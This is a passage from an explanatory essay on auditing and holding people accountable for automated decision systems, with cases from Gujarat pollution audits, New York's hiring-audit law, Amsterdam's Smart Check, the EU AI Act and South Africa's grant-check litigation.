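- Engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of readings, which the researchers call back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

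Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives caused the improvement, rather than the selection of more honest firms.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties because the regulator reserved these for readings far above the limit.

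The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the work, and back-checks alone would not remove the advantage of being known as lenient.

They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. Software is in one way easier to back-check than a factory, because pollution can change between two visits, while a second auditor can run the same version on the same data and should usually get the same figures. Back-checks could catch an auditor who reports an error rate of 5% when it is 15%, but not one who accepts the builder's definition of an error, because the second auditor would use it too. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas a truthful report on software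 changes little if nobody has to act on it.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to choose among candidates for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must test the software each year for race and gender bias, and the employer must publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

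The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the software. A program that picked candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1, even though it would be useless for finding good employees.

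*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, and those it does not cover do not have to publish anything. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit public by early November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

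The audits that do exist may also be hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), city officials had trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their software nor published an audit,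 though these employers probably have the most to hide.

New York City similarly relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, and a later state audit criticised it for this, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). An agency that fails to mention a tool is unlikely to face questions about it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Officials in Amsterdam tested a system called Smart Check, found problems and dropped it. It was meant to help the city decide which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, an official list of government systems, the model used 15 data points and was trained on historical data. An employee then checked the applications it selected.

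Early tests of Amsterdam's welfare model found bias, and the city revised the model, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. When officials tried the revised model on real applications, some bias remained, including against women, and the city abandoned the system. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says the first version unfairly singled out migrants and men, and the later version unfairly singled out Dutch nationals and women.

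The reversal may have occurred because records of past investigations cover only the people staff chose to investigate. A model can look fair on those records and still treat new applicants unfairly. Chance may also have contributed, since a short pilot may include too few people to measure small differences between groups.

The city had said in advance that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for residents. According to the Pulitzer Center, it then dropped Smart Check despite investing a great deal of time and money, and it gave the journalists several versions of the model and data from the pilot in response to a public records request. Few of the agencies described so far have been as open. But without Smart Check, caseworkers choose whom to investigate, and they may be biased too, in ways that are harder to measure.

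### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats many allocation systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also document their main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system is meant to optimise. An investigator could use this documentation to identify a proxy such as predicted cost without reading the code.

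The safeguard is limited because developers of benefit systems assess their own compliance. Regulators can demand the full documents, but the public sees only a summary in a database. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A points table like Portland's would probably not count as AI, though it can determine who gets a home just as a predictive model can.

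The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Under the Act as passed, systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether the duties work.

### South Africa's grant checks

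A court can order a government to stop using a system, which most auditors cannot do. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults with little or no income. SASSA, the agency that runs the grant, automatically checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. Applicants qualify only if their income is R624 a month or less.

The bank check counted any deposit as income. Suppose a woman earns R200 a month from casual work, and a neighbour pays R500 into her account for her to pass on to a relative. Her deposits come to R700, so the system refuses her. The regulations mentioned verification with banks but did not say that money held for someone else counted as income.

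In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court held both checks unconstitutional. He ruled that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He also ended the rules that people could apply only online and could not submit new evidence on appeal.

Twala did not need to examine any code, because SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports, the parties agreed that the databases were out of date, and applicants the system had refused gave sworn statements. In a 2021 report, university researchers and Treasury officials had suggested that 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people were refused because of errors in the data.

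Twala also concluded that the government kept using the checks to save money. This is plausible, since the government knew about the errors and had budgeted for 10.5 million recipients while estimating that 18.3 million people qualified. But it is not certain, because the applicants themselves said that the databases also let in people who did not qualify, which looks more like carelessness than an attempt to save money. The Treasury said the checks were there to prevent fraud and misuse.

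The government appealed. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the government's lawyers argued that replacing automation with human checks would cause "administrative paralysis" in a system of about 15 million people. They accepted that old data could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal. The groups that brought the case replied that a government that wants fewer recipients should change the criteria openly.

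*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups also cited a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. The appeal rejection rate is little evidence of whether the refusals were right, because applicants who cannot submit new evidence have no good way to correct an old record.

The Supreme Court of Appeal still had not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). The groups had started the case in July 2023 (Wits University, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, 2026). Someone the system has wrongly refused every month since the High Court's judgment has lost 22 payments, or R8,140.

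### Holding individuals to account

Courts may be needed less often if particular people have to answer for an agency's choices. The agency could, for example, name a person responsible for each major choice, such as the objective, the cut-offs and the exceptions. British regulators have required something similar of banks since 2016. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to ensure that a supplier was ready for the bank's 2018 move to new software, which locked many customers out of their accounts.

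The evidence that naming a responsible person prevents such failures is weak. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the rules had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. Naming one person can also encourage everyone else to stop worrying about the problem, or make that person too cautious.

Professional duties could give a programmer a reason to refuse a bad instruction. Doctors can lose their licences for serious misconduct, but most programmers need no licence. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, tells its members in its code of ethics to put the public good first. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in invented ethical situations. Asking people to consider the code made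 no detectable difference to their answers. This is evidence against relying on a written code, but it does not show what programmers would do if they needed a licence and could lose it.

The evidence about whistleblowers is better. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where people who reveal fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. In other industries, employees exposed only 14%. Industries differ in other ways, but the gap suggests rewards encourage people to come forward. Protection from retaliation also matters, because 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

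Rewarding employees with a share of the money their reports recover would do less for people whom a system wrongly refuses. Reporting overpayments can help the government recover money, but reporting wrongful refusals will usually cost it money, leaving nothing to share. Legislators would have to fund rewards for reports of wrongful refusals separately.

Protecting staff who give warnings also does little good if nobody acts on them, as happened with Sandra Palmen's memo about the Dutch childcare investigations. An agency could require senior officials to answer such a memo in writing within 30 days and send both documents to an outside auditor.
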